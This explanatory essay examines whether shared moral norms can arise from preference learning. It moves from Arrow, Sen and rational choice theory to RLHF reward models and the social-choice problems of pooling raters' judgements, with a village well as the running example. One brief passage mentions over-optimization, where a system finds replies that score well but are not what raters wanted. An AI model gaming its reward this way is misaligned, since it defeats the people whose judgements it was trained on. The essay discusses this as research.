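# Can shared moral norms emerge from preference learning?

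## What does it mean to treat values as given?

Preference learning is a set of methods for using people's choices or comparisons to infer a score for options or behaviour, usually so that a machine can act on it. AI developers use it to teach their systems values. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train the system towards the kind of answer people pick. This builds on an older idea from rational choice theory, which dominates economics and has spread well beyond it. Rational choice theorists start with what people want and work out what they will do.

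Moral norms are awkward to treat as preferences, because people regard a rule such as "keep your promises" as binding on everyone, including those who would rather break it. Whether preference learning can produce such rules depends a good deal on what it assumes about preferences.

Suppose a village of 100 households shares one well. In a drought the well refills by 2,000 litres a day, so an equal share is 20 litres per household, but every household would like 30. If one household takes the extra ten litres, each household loses a tenth of a litre, which nobody notices. If they all take it, they draw 3,000 litres a day and the well runs dry. Hechter and Kanazawa (1997), in *Sociological Rational Choice Theory*, give the overgrazed common as the classic case of this kind, in which each person acts sensibly given what the others do and the outcome is one nobody intended.

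### Preference, utility and rational choice

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason for it. Because it is a comparison, it differs from a desire. Freese (2008) points out in *Preferences and the Explanation of Social Behavior* that someone can want neither of two things and still prefer one of them. A household, for example, can prefer muddy water to none. Freese also describes an ice-cream eater who thinks chocolate tastes better but prefers vanilla because she believes it is healthier. The ranking alone does not show the reason for it.

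Rational choice theory requires a person's preferences to be consistent. In his 1950 article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow reduced this requirement to two axioms. Here, *x R y* means "this person likes *x* at least as much as *y*".

- For any options *x* and *y*, either *x R y* or *y R x* (or both, in which case the person is indifferent).
- If *x R y* and *y R z*, then *x R z*.

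Someone who satisfies both axioms can rank all the options from best to worst, with ties. Choosing rationally then means taking the highest-ranked option available. In Arrow's account, the chooser settles the ranking before learning which options will be available. Arrow concludes that if you know what a person would pick from every pair of options, you know what she would pick from any larger set. This result matters for machines, and it is why a set of two-way comparisons can look like a complete record of what someone values.

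A utility function is a numerical score for options that reproduces a person's preferences. For a finite list, we can give each option a score *u* equal to the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. Then *x R y* (*x* is at least as good as *y*) holds exactly when *u(x)* ≥ *u(y)*. A household that ranks 30 litres above 20 and 20 above 10 gets the scores 3, 2 and 1. The scores 100, 7 and 1 would work just as well, because only the order matters. Early utilitarians took utility to be happiness. Freese notes that rational-actor models have since dropped the psychology, and "utility" now means whatever a person's choices maximise. We can therefore say that a household maximises its utility without knowing what it cares about.

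### Arrow's assumption

None of this explains where the ranking comes from, and Arrow decided not to ask. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the book-length version of the same study, he assumes that individual values "are taken as data", meaning that the theorist does not explain them. He also assumes that the decision process, whether a vote, a market or an argument beside the well, cannot alter them (passage reproduced in Quotewise, a collection of quotations).

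Arrow calls this the standard view in economics and in the classical liberal creed, though he acknowledges that the economists Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had called it unrealistic. He doesn't try to refute them, but keeps the assumption because if the method of choosing can affect what people value, it becomes much harder to say what it means for one method to be better than another. Suppose a village meeting leaves households content with 20 litres of water, while an auction leaves them wanting 40. Each method would then be judged by wants it helped to produce, so the village would no longer have an independent standard for comparing them.

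Economists call preferences "exogenous", or given, when a theory takes them as its starting data and does not explain them. Socially formed, or "endogenous", preferences are those a theory explains as products of norms, upbringing or interaction. In *Rational Choice, Deliberative Democracy, And Preference Transformation*, Landwehr considers this the main analytical contrast between rational choice theory and theories of democracy that centre on public argument. In her wording, rational choice theory assumes only that preferences stay stable for the period in question and come from outside the decision process. A theorist can therefore accept that people learned what to want from their parents and still treat those wants as given for the length of one meeting.

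### Given values need not be selfish

This assumption is separate from the assumption that everybody is selfish, though people often confuse the two. In Arrow's account, a person may rank states of society by any standard. A snob may rank them by his relative income, and a believer in equality by how equal incomes are. Arrow calls a ranking by one's own consumption a person's *tastes*, and a ranking that adds standards of fairness a person's *values*, though he doubts that the line is sharp, since people also enjoy a neighbour's well-kept lawn. Hechter and Kanazawa likewise allow complete altruism. The theory requires, in their phrase, that people be "self-interested, not selfish", meaning that they pursue their own values, whatever those are. If each of the 100 households wanted its extra ten litres for a sick friend, its preferences would still be taken as given, and the well would still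 run dry.

The confusion is understandable because much applied work does assume something close to selfishness. Hechter and Kanazawa distinguish "thin" models, which require only that preferences be stable and consistent, from "thick" ones, which specify what people want, most often wealth and sometimes power or prestige. *The Role of Values in Rational Choice Theory* (Hechter, 1994) calls the usual choice the "typical value assumption" that people pursue private goods that are useful for getting other things. The defence is that individual passions, such as one for Mozart or horse racing, tend to cancel out in a large group, leaving the common interest in money.

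That defence depends on the passions being randomly distributed. Hechter lists non-random values among the conditions under which the typical assumption should be reconsidered, and shared norms clearly meet that condition. If 100 households all think it shameful to overdraw, their values push in the same direction and don't cancel out. The assumption that people are selfish is therefore least reliable where norms are strong. This objection doesn't apply to the thinner assumption that values are given, which has to be assessed separately.

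### Why a theorist might take values as given

The first reason to treat values as given is tractability. Values are far harder to measure than prices or laws, and Hechter and Kanazawa consider people's survey answers about their own values problematic evidence. Rational choice theory must also account for both individuals and the social structures they create together, so it simplifies the individual to stay manageable. Freese similarly defends the concept of preference as a way of putting the "messy and mysterious" inside of a person into a black box. But thin models are not very informative. Hechter and Kanazawa admit that such a model can fit nearly any behaviour after the event.

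A weightier reason to treat values as given is respect for people's own judgement. Arrow contrasts his approach with the Platonic idea of a social good that exists independently of anyone's desires and that philosophers are best placed to discover. People have used that idea to justify rule by an elite, though he grants that it doesn't necessarily lead there. He instead requires "citizens' sovereignty", which means that no social choice is fixed regardless of what the citizens want. He is also suspicious of anyone who would filter preferences before counting them. He argues that a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land is formally no different from his distaste for heathens on another continent. Most people would count the first and ignore the second, which is itself a value judgement.

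This is a good argument against overruling people, but a weaker one for treating their preferences as fixed, because people's judgement includes their readiness to revise it. Landwehr gives the example of a shopper who wants fresh vegetables for their vitamins, and wants vitamins because she wants a long life. When she learns that frozen vegetables contain more vitamins, she changes her mind. Respecting her judgement means respecting that change. On Landwehr's account, such information would leave only her wish for a long life unchanged, since she does not derive it from anything else.

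Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose the boldest version of the assumption, that tastes are stable over time and much alike in everyone, as much a part of the landscape as the Rocky Mountains. When behaviour differs, the economist must therefore always keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker reject the ordinary version as too easy because it lets the economist stop at a difference in taste and leave the problem to some other discipline. Arrow, by contrast, had allowed that people value different things.

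Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this pattern while keeping taste constant. The listener has an unchanging utility function *U(M, Z)*, where *M* is music appreciation and *Z* is everything else. He cannot buy appreciation but produces it from his time *t* and his skill *S*, so that *M = M(t, S)*, and past listening adds to *S*. An hour of music therefore yields more appreciation to a practised listener, so each unit takes less time and he consumes more of it. With heroin, past euphoria instead reduces the capacity for future euphoria, so each unit takes more heroin and the user enjoys less of it. He may still take more heroin if needing more for each unit reduces his demand for euphoria only a little.

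Stigler and Becker's proposal is ingenious, and they are candid about its limits. They say that it cannot be proved directly and must be judged by its usefulness, and that it is easy to list things they cannot explain, such as why polygynous societies have become so rare. A sceptic can add that nobody observes the listener's "skill" apart from the listening it is supposed to explain, so the proposal may only have relabelled a change of taste as a change of skill. Knight, who belonged to the same Chicago School a generation earlier, would probably have been among the sceptics. Hart (2019) relays an argument by Emmett, a scholar of Knight's work, that Knight would have rejected the proposal completely.

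The method is still useful when applied to the village. If one village keeps to 20 litres and the next does not, Stigler and Becker would have us ask how far it is to another spring, how easily the neighbours can see the buckets, and how much a bad reputation hurts someone there. Their method treats a norm as a price made up of sanctions, which are any rewards or penalties for keeping or breaking the norm, including praise and blame. This account leaves out the fact that the neighbours who do the blaming think the blame is deserved.

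### The sociologists' complaint

Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who did most to put values at the centre of his discipline, thought that economists had left out the most important factor, values. *Sociology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) summarises his 1935 essay on ultimate values, which argues that people draw their ultimate ends from a common stock that their society supplies, rather than picking them at random. In ancient Greece these ends centred on the city-state, and in medieval Europe on the church. Institutions, by which Parsons meant rules about which ends and means are allowable, connect these distant ends to daily work. Some people obey the rules because they see moral authority in them, as expressions of the common values, and others because obedience brings them esteem or helps them avoid penalties. Social Theory Applied (2013), an academic blog, describes values in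 this scheme as the missing link in the utilitarian chain of means, ends and conditions.

The complaint applies to the village. If we take each household's wants as an independent given, it is a remarkable coincidence that all 100 households condemn overdrawing.

Rational choice sociologists came to accept much of this. In *De Gustibus Est Disputandum*, Kanazawa (2001) draws on Hechter's work to say that rational choice theory can explain behaviour by institutions and values, and institutions by earlier behaviour, but leaves values unexplained. Kanazawa adds that inferring preferences from choices does not help, because it measures preferences without showing where they come from. Hechter, whose aim is narrower than Parsons's, wants to know when the theory's usual assumptions about values are safe.

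Arrow's theorem shows that groups cannot in general base their decisions on one common preference that combines all their members' tastes and values (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*). In his 1950 article, Arrow concluded that each person's values must include "socioethical norms", and that these must be similar enough across society to avoid this difficulty. His starting point did not supply that similarity, and he did not explain how it would arise.

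Parsons's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. Saying that society supplies common values doesn't explain how it does so, a gap that theories of preference formation try to fill. The values also predict conduct poorly. Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, cite the Southern landowners Gunnar Myrdal interviewed for his study of race in America, who spoke earnestly about honesty but also bragged about cheating Black people.

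### Conventions, norms and three questions

The village example illustrates three things that "norm" can mean. A convention is a shared pattern that each person wants to follow as long as the others do. If the eastern households draw water at dawn and the western ones at dusk, nobody gains by turning up at the wrong hour, and the opposite arrangement would work just as well. A social norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group share and regard as obligatory for them. The 20-litre limit becomes a social norm when the villagers think they owe it to each other to keep to it, even though each would still like 30. A moral norm is one that people take to bind them whatever they want and whatever their group does. "Do not let a stranger die of thirst beside your well" could be a moral norm even in a village that has always turned strangers away.

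An account of such norms has to answer three questions: why the pattern of behaviour arises (regularity), why people regard it as binding (acceptance), and whether they are right to do so (validity). A norm can have some of these properties without the others. Myrdal's landowners accepted a norm of honesty but did not regularly keep it. Or suppose the villagers bar one despised family from the well, and everyone, including the family, thinks this proper. The pattern is regular and accepted, but it may still be wrong.

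Some thinkers doubt that the validity question has an answer. Max Weber, in Steinert's account, held that the choice of ultimate values is not a rational matter and that reason cannot settle conflicts between them. If he is right, there is nothing left to study once we know what people accept and why. Jürgen Habermas, in Landwehr's summary, held the opposite view, that people can criticise and justify moral claims in the same way as claims of fact. On Habermas's view, a complete and accurate record of what all 100 households want would still leave open whether the barred family has a claim to the water.

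## What does a system learn from people's preferences?

AI developers have only a sample of people's choices between two options, and they derive a score from it. Whether that score reflects a norm like the 20-litre limit depends on how the developers build the score and on what people had in mind when they chose.

### From choices to a score

Suppose a villager asks an AI assistant how to draw ten extra litres at night without the neighbours noticing. The system writes two replies. Reply A suggests talking to the neighbours first, and reply B explains how to muffle the bucket. The developer shows both to 100 raters, the people it employs to compare answers, and 73 choose A.

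To get from votes to scores, the developer needs a model of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in physics. It assumes that people lean towards the option they value more but don't always pick it:

*P(c)* ∝ exp(*β* · E[*U(c)*])

Here *P(c)* is the probability of choosing option *c*, and E[*U(c)*] is its expected utility, the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by how likely each one is. The number *β* measures how reliably people choose the better option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time. For two replies with rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the formula becomes what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

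*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

With *β* set to 1 and 73% of votes for reply A, the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99, so reply A scores about one point more than reply B. An even split would give a gap of 0, 88% a gap of about 2, and 95% a gap of about 3. The scale is arbitrary. With *β* at 2, the same votes would give a gap of about half a point, and adding ten points to every score would leave the gaps unchanged.

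In practice, the developer trains a neural network, called the reward model, that takes a request and a reply and outputs a number. For each comparison, the penalty is −ln of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. With these 100 raters, the average penalty per comparison is 0.69 for a gap of 0 and 0.86 for a gap of 3. For a gap of 1 it is 0.58, which is almost the lowest possible.

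Training repeats this over many comparisons, and the network can then score replies that nobody has compared. If reply A scores one point above B, and B scores one point above C, the model predicts that 88% of raters would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared the two. The model follows Arrow's idea of building a ranking from pairs, but it also estimates how far apart the replies are.

In the last step, the AI system writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers call the whole sequence reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list over-optimization among its known technical problems, meaning that the system finds replies that score well but aren't what the raters wanted.

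Inverse reinforcement learning learns from behavior instead of comparisons. The learner observes an expert, assumes the expert is collecting as much reward as possible, and looks for a reward function that would make this behavior the best option. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions can explain the same behavior, so researchers add further criteria to choose among them. Direct preference optimization uses comparisons without a separate reward model. It adjusts the AI system directly to make the chosen replies more likely relative to the rejected ones.

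Developers also train on written principles. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then trains on the revisions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, find that researchers increasingly use AI models to compare answers too, partly because human raters are slow and expensive.

Written principles can be used together with comparisons. Often a principle supplies the question, such as which of two replies is less harmful, and a person or a model answers by choosing one. Principles can also influence which models customers choose. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed that constitutional AI aligns them with values, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

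### Assumptions behind the score

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the outlook behind these methods "preferentist" and sum it up in four theses:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- To align an AI system with one person is to have it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
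- To align it with many people is to have it satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard these views as a cluster and think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. The thesis about behaviour is rational choice theory with some noise added, and it usually also takes preferences as given. They write that most alignment methods assume a person's preferences stay the same over time and do not depend on other people or social norms.

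Reward functions also have trouble with some ordinary norms, such as keeping promises. A reward function usually scores one action in one situation at a time, and the total is the sum of those scores. Suppose a household promised yesterday to leave tonight's share of the well water to a neighbour. The well and the bucket look the same tonight whether or not anyone promised, so the reward function cannot score taking the water as a breach unless the developer has included a record of promises in the description of the situation.

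Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use promise-keeping as an example of this weakness. Utility functions that score whole histories can represent a promise, but unless their form is restricted further, far too many of them fit any behaviour the learner observes.

### Liking, fear and duty

Three households each take ten litres less from a well than they could. One dislikes the taste of the water, another would take more but fears what the neighbours would say, and the third thinks taking more would be wrong. Anyone measuring the water level would record the same choice three times, although only the third household treats the limit as a binding norm.

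The economist Amartya Sen (1977) drew a related distinction between sympathy and commitment in *Rational Fools*, his critique of the assumption that people always act in their own interest. A person acts from sympathy when concern for others affects her own welfare. If a neighbour's thirst distresses her, leaving the water makes her feel better too. She acts from commitment when she leaves the water even though she expects to be worse off than if she had taken it.

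Sen writes that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". He accepts that assuming self-interest works well enough for purchases of private goods, but thinks an account of goods that people use in common, such as a road or a public park, must include commitment. A village well is also used in common.

Sen complains that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect too much of it. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), a philosophy blog post, he says this ordering is supposed to reflect the person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe what she actually does. Describing a villager who would like 30 litres, thinks she should take 20 and takes 25 requires at least three orderings. *Rational Fools* therefore calls for a richer structure that includes "metarankings",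 or rankings of rankings. The villager might, for example, rank the ordering that puts 20 litres first above the one that puts 30 first, even on days when she doesn't live up to it.

A rational choice theorist can reply that the ranking can include duty along with everything else, as it does in Arrow's "values". But nobody can then tell from the ranking whether duty played a part. The 73 raters who chose reply A may have found B's tone unpleasant, worried that the developer would mark them down for choosing B, or thought it wrong to help someone cheat. A choice made for any of these reasons adds the same amount to the one-point gap.

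Different reasons lead to different choices when circumstances change. The frightened household takes the water on a moonless night, and the fussy one takes it after someone improves the taste. A developer who thought to collect more varied observations could therefore better distinguish the motives. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues partly address this problem with a method that gives each value its own reward component and learns how much weight each person puts on it. They test it on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a simplified Shanghai road network. The researchers supply the list of values at the start, so the method does not discover which values matter.

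### Why behaviour alone cannot settle what people want

A deeper problem would remain even with unlimited observation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sets it out formally, describing a person by two unknowns. The reward function *R* represents what she wants, and the "planner" *p* represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy *π*, which is what she does in every possible situation, so *p(R)* = *π*. The observer knows *π* perfectly and has to work out *p* and *R*.

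Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since one can always define a planner that produces *π* whatever the reward. Three extreme pairs show what this allows. Take a household that always stops at 20 litres:

- It wants to stop at 20 litres and is perfectly rational.
- It wants to do anything other than stop at 20 litres and is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what it wants least.
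- It wants nothing at all and stops at 20 litres mechanically.

All three descriptions predict the same behavior every day, including during droughts, so further observation can't distinguish between them. A machine that guesses wrongly can also do a lot of damage. For any policy it follows, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. In any reasonable programming language, the extreme pairs are among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible account of a person also gives an account that is about as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann further argue, but do not prove, that a realistic account of human wants and biases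 is more complicated than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

This matters for norms because people often break the ones they hold. Myrdal's landowners praised honesty but cheated. Someone who saw only the cheating could not tell whether they valued honesty and failed to act on it, or did not value it at all. Their praise is also behaviour, so it helps answer that question only if we assume something about when people speak sincerely.

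Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and compare the gap they fill to David Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, but a crude one, because it treats mistakes as random. For example, if raters regularly mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the reward model will record that they value confidence.

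Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. This would rule out the anti-rational household and give more weight to choices made after longer thought. Either way, developers have to agree on what counts as a mistake before they can learn anyone's values.

### Raters bring their norms with them

A good defence of preference learning is that developers who collect comparisons usually ask raters which reply is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, rather than what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critics of preferentism, also make this point. They describe the raters' answers as judgements of how good something is of its kind, based on standards such as harmlessness. In their view, developers have misdescribed their own methods, which in practice fit AI systems to the norms for a particular role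 and use preferences only as data about those norms.

Preference learning can pick up a social norm that conflicts with what everybody wants, if raters are asked to judge conduct. If we ask each household in the village how much water it would like, all 100 say 30 litres. If we instead ask who behaved better, the neighbour who drew 20 litres or the one who drew 30, nearly everyone picks the one who drew 20. A reward model trained on those answers will give overdrawing a lower score, even though every rater would like to overdraw. Sen's distinction also matters less here, because raters are judging conduct rather than making a choice that affects their own welfare.

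The system depends heavily on who the raters are. In a 2022 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledges that its method for training GPT-3 to follow instructions captures the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters overlook some form of discrimination, systems trained on their answers will almost certainly cause harm. In the village that bars one family from the well, raters would score a reply defending the ban above one that questions it, and the reward model would accurately copy the unjust norm.

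Alignment researchers seldom say whose norms they are using. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and deal with value alignment. They ranked these by citations, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the five annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about how it treats values. The table shows some of the findings and how often the annotators agreed.

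| Finding | Share of the 94 papers | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Does not name a group whose values count | 91% | 80% |
| Describes values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% |
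| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

Only 9% of the papers based values on principles. The findings about static values and thin descriptions deserve little weight, since the annotators agreed on those questions only about half the time. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but their published figures for each question average about 70%.

The review's four starting papers all concern learning from human feedback, so the papers citing them unsurprisingly rely on preferences and reward maximisation. The review is therefore good evidence about one influential line of research up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the whole field or how companies train their models now.

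### Copying a norm and explaining it

Even with ideal raters, reproducing a norm does not explain it. The villagers had the 20-litre limit before anyone asked them to compare replies. Preference learning takes their judgments as given and leaves open how 100 households came to share them. The comparisons are evidence that people accept the limit, but they do not show why people accept it or whether they are right to.

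This difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose the drought ends and the well refills by 4,000 litres a day. Every household can now take its 30 litres, with 1,000 litres left over each day. Villagers who know what the limit was for will drop it, but a reward model trained during the drought will keep giving lower scores to anyone who takes 25 litres until someone collects new comparisons.

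A large language model might do better, because it has also learned from a lot of human writing about wells, droughts and fairness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such models have some grasp of moral concepts and can do rudimentary moral reasoning, though they doubt that this reasoning is reliable. But the model would be using reasons that people wrote down elsewhere. The drought-time comparisons record only that raters preferred 20 litres to 30, not that the limit was meant to keep the well from running dry.

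## Does combining many people's preferences give a shared norm?

When the villagers agreed about who had behaved better at the well, it hardly mattered how a developer combined their answers. It matters a great deal when they disagree. Suppose the drought goes on and the village considers three rules for rationing the 2,000 litres a day:

- Rule A gives every household the same amount.
- Rule B gives every person the same amount, so large families get more.
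- Rule C counts goats as well as people.

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. For example, it might combine the rankings of 100 households. The 55 small households rank A first, B second and C last. The other 45, which have many children and a few goats, rank B first, C second and A last.

### Votes that go round in circles

The obvious method is to vote on the options two at a time. Here A beats each rival by 55 to 45, and everybody prefers B to C, so the village's ranking is A, B, C. But this method doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose instead that 34 households rank the rules A, B, C, 33 rank them B, C, A, and 33 rank them C, A, B. Then 67 households prefer A to B, 67 prefer B to C, and 66 prefer C to A. Although each household's ranking is consistent, the majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't give the village a ranking.

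The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. It gives whoever sets the order of the votes a lot of power over the result. If the village first chooses between A and B and then puts the winner against C, rule C wins. If it starts with B and C, rule A wins. Arrow thought the paradox had recently occurred in the US Congress, when it chose between no federal aid for schools, aid for public schools only, and aid for both public and parochial schools. Discussion beforehand might bring people's rankings close enough together to prevent a cycle, but a method of counting votes can't rely on that.

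### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors studied voting methods one at a time. Arrow listed properties that a method might need and asked which methods have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his conditions in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any consistent rankings that people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
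- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the resulting ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether A ends up above B depends only on how people rank A against B.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options and at least two people, no method meets all five conditions.

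One standard proof uses Condorcet's pattern. A group of households is decisive if the village must rank one rule above another whenever everyone in the group does. The Pareto condition makes all 100 households together decisive. Suppose the eastern half ranks the rules A, B, C and the western half ranks them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so the village must rank B above C. If the village also ranks A above C, it follows the eastern half's preference against the western half's. If it doesn't, C ranks at least as high as A, so B ranks above A, and the village follows the western half's preference against the eastern half's.

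Because of independence, that half would still win on that pair whatever anyone thought of the third rule. Similar steps show that the half is decisive about every pair. We can then split the decisive half in two, give all the other households the ranking C, A, B, and run the argument again. Repeating this leaves a single decisive household, which is a dictator.

Any method therefore fails at least one condition. Majority voting, for example, does not guarantee a ranking. Arrow called the conditions value judgements and recognised that satisfying them all is not always desirable. His theorem also depends on using only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. He saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's.

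Arrow noted that a society ruled by a traditional code, such as a religious one, avoids the difficulty because, in the ideal case, its members have a common will. But such people already share a norm, so their case doesn't help villagers who hope to get one by voting.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem, which does use the strength of people's preferences. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use it to justify adding up utilities. The theorem assumes that people rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, and that they do so by expected utility. It also assumes that society's ranking has the same form, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum:

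*W(x)* = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here *u*₁(*x*) is the first person's utility from option *x*, and *w*₁ is the weight that society gives to that person.

Suppose each household gives its favourite rule a utility of 1 and its least favourite 0. Suppose it also finds its middle rule exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two, so the middle rule gets 0.5. With equal weights, A scores 55, B scores 72.5 and C scores 22.5, so B wins. If the small households count double, A scores 110 and B scores 100, so A wins.

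Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Its assumptions allow a weight of zero, so a village could satisfy them while ignoring a despised family. Equal weights aren't a neutral default either, because we could multiply one household's utilities by ten and divide its weight by ten without changing any result. Someone has to decide how to compare one household's thirst with another's before equal weights have a definite meaning.

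Wojtowicz and colleagues take the weights as given and show how to maximise the weighted sum while limiting the harm to any person or group. The developer has to choose those limits too. Before any preferences can be combined, someone must answer the moral question of whose interests count and for how much.

### The Borda count inside a reward model

Suppose a developer asks the 100 households to compare three replies, each recommending one of the rationing rules. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a single reward model fitted to all the answers ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

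| Rule | Points from the 55 small households | Points from the 45 large ones | Total | Average vote share against a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 | 55% |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 | 72.5% |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5% |

So B wins, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other options. The totals are twice the weighted sums above because a Borda count in effect treats each person's options as evenly spaced and gives everyone equal weight.

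The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a model that can give each reply any score. Under those conditions, the fitted reward model matches each reply's average vote share but may not match the vote between any two particular replies. With *β* set to 1, the model scores B about 0.53 points above A, and A about 0.99 above C. It therefore predicts that 63% of households prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

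If the developer drops C, A beats B by 55 to 45 and gets the higher score. No household has changed its mind about A or B, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's independence condition. The same would happen if reply C recommended rule B in clumsier words, since every household would still place it just below B. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) think this problem arises naturally with language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer. A reply's score can then depend on how many near-copies happened to be in the sample.

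There is still a good case for B, because nobody ranks it last, while 45 households rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say that a Borda count selects compromises over divisive options, though critics complain that it also favours bland ones.

But many developers first take a majority vote on each pair of replies and train only on the results. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Rule A wins two contests, so it comes first. In the village, this step decides which rule the assistant recommends, though a developer may think of it as removing noise from the data.

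Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If the 55 small households claim to prefer C to B, the totals become 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, so A wins. If the large households expect this, they can put C first. C then wins with 145 points, although every household really prefers B to C.

Pooling preferences causes trouble even when raters disagree because they apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time. A model trained on both preferred it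 25% of the time, matching neither of the models trained on a single standard.

### Overruling a unanimous vote

A Borda count at least respects unanimity, since an option that everybody prefers to another always gets more points. Reward models used in practice may not respect it, because they have to score new replies from their features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studied the simplest kind, a linear reward, which describes each reply by a fixed list of numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a score.

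Ge and colleagues studied two conditions for combining preferences into a reward model. Pareto optimality requires the model to score one reply above another if every voter prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it. They proved that fitting a linear reward with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate both conditions.

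Their example has two groups of voters and replies with two features. One group likes both features equally, while the other dislikes the first feature and doesn't care about the second. The groups disagree about replies that differ widely, and with suitable group sizes the best-fitting reward model rewards the first feature and ignores the second. If a near-copy of one reply has slightly less of the first feature and rather more of the second, both groups prefer the near-copy, but the reward model scores it lower than the original.

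Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, 2026) found an incorrect value in the published proof but say that the proof works once the value is corrected. Ge and colleagues also designed a method that meets both conditions. It ranks replies from the top down by how many contests each one wins, and gives a reply a position only if a linear reward can put it there without overruling a unanimous preference.

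More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer. The paper treats written principles as the voters, so when Pareto optimality fails, a reply could score higher than another that is more helpful and less toxic. For linear rewards, the paper restores Pareto optimality by assuming that the comparisons are equally long and spread evenly in every direction, but majority consistency can still fail.

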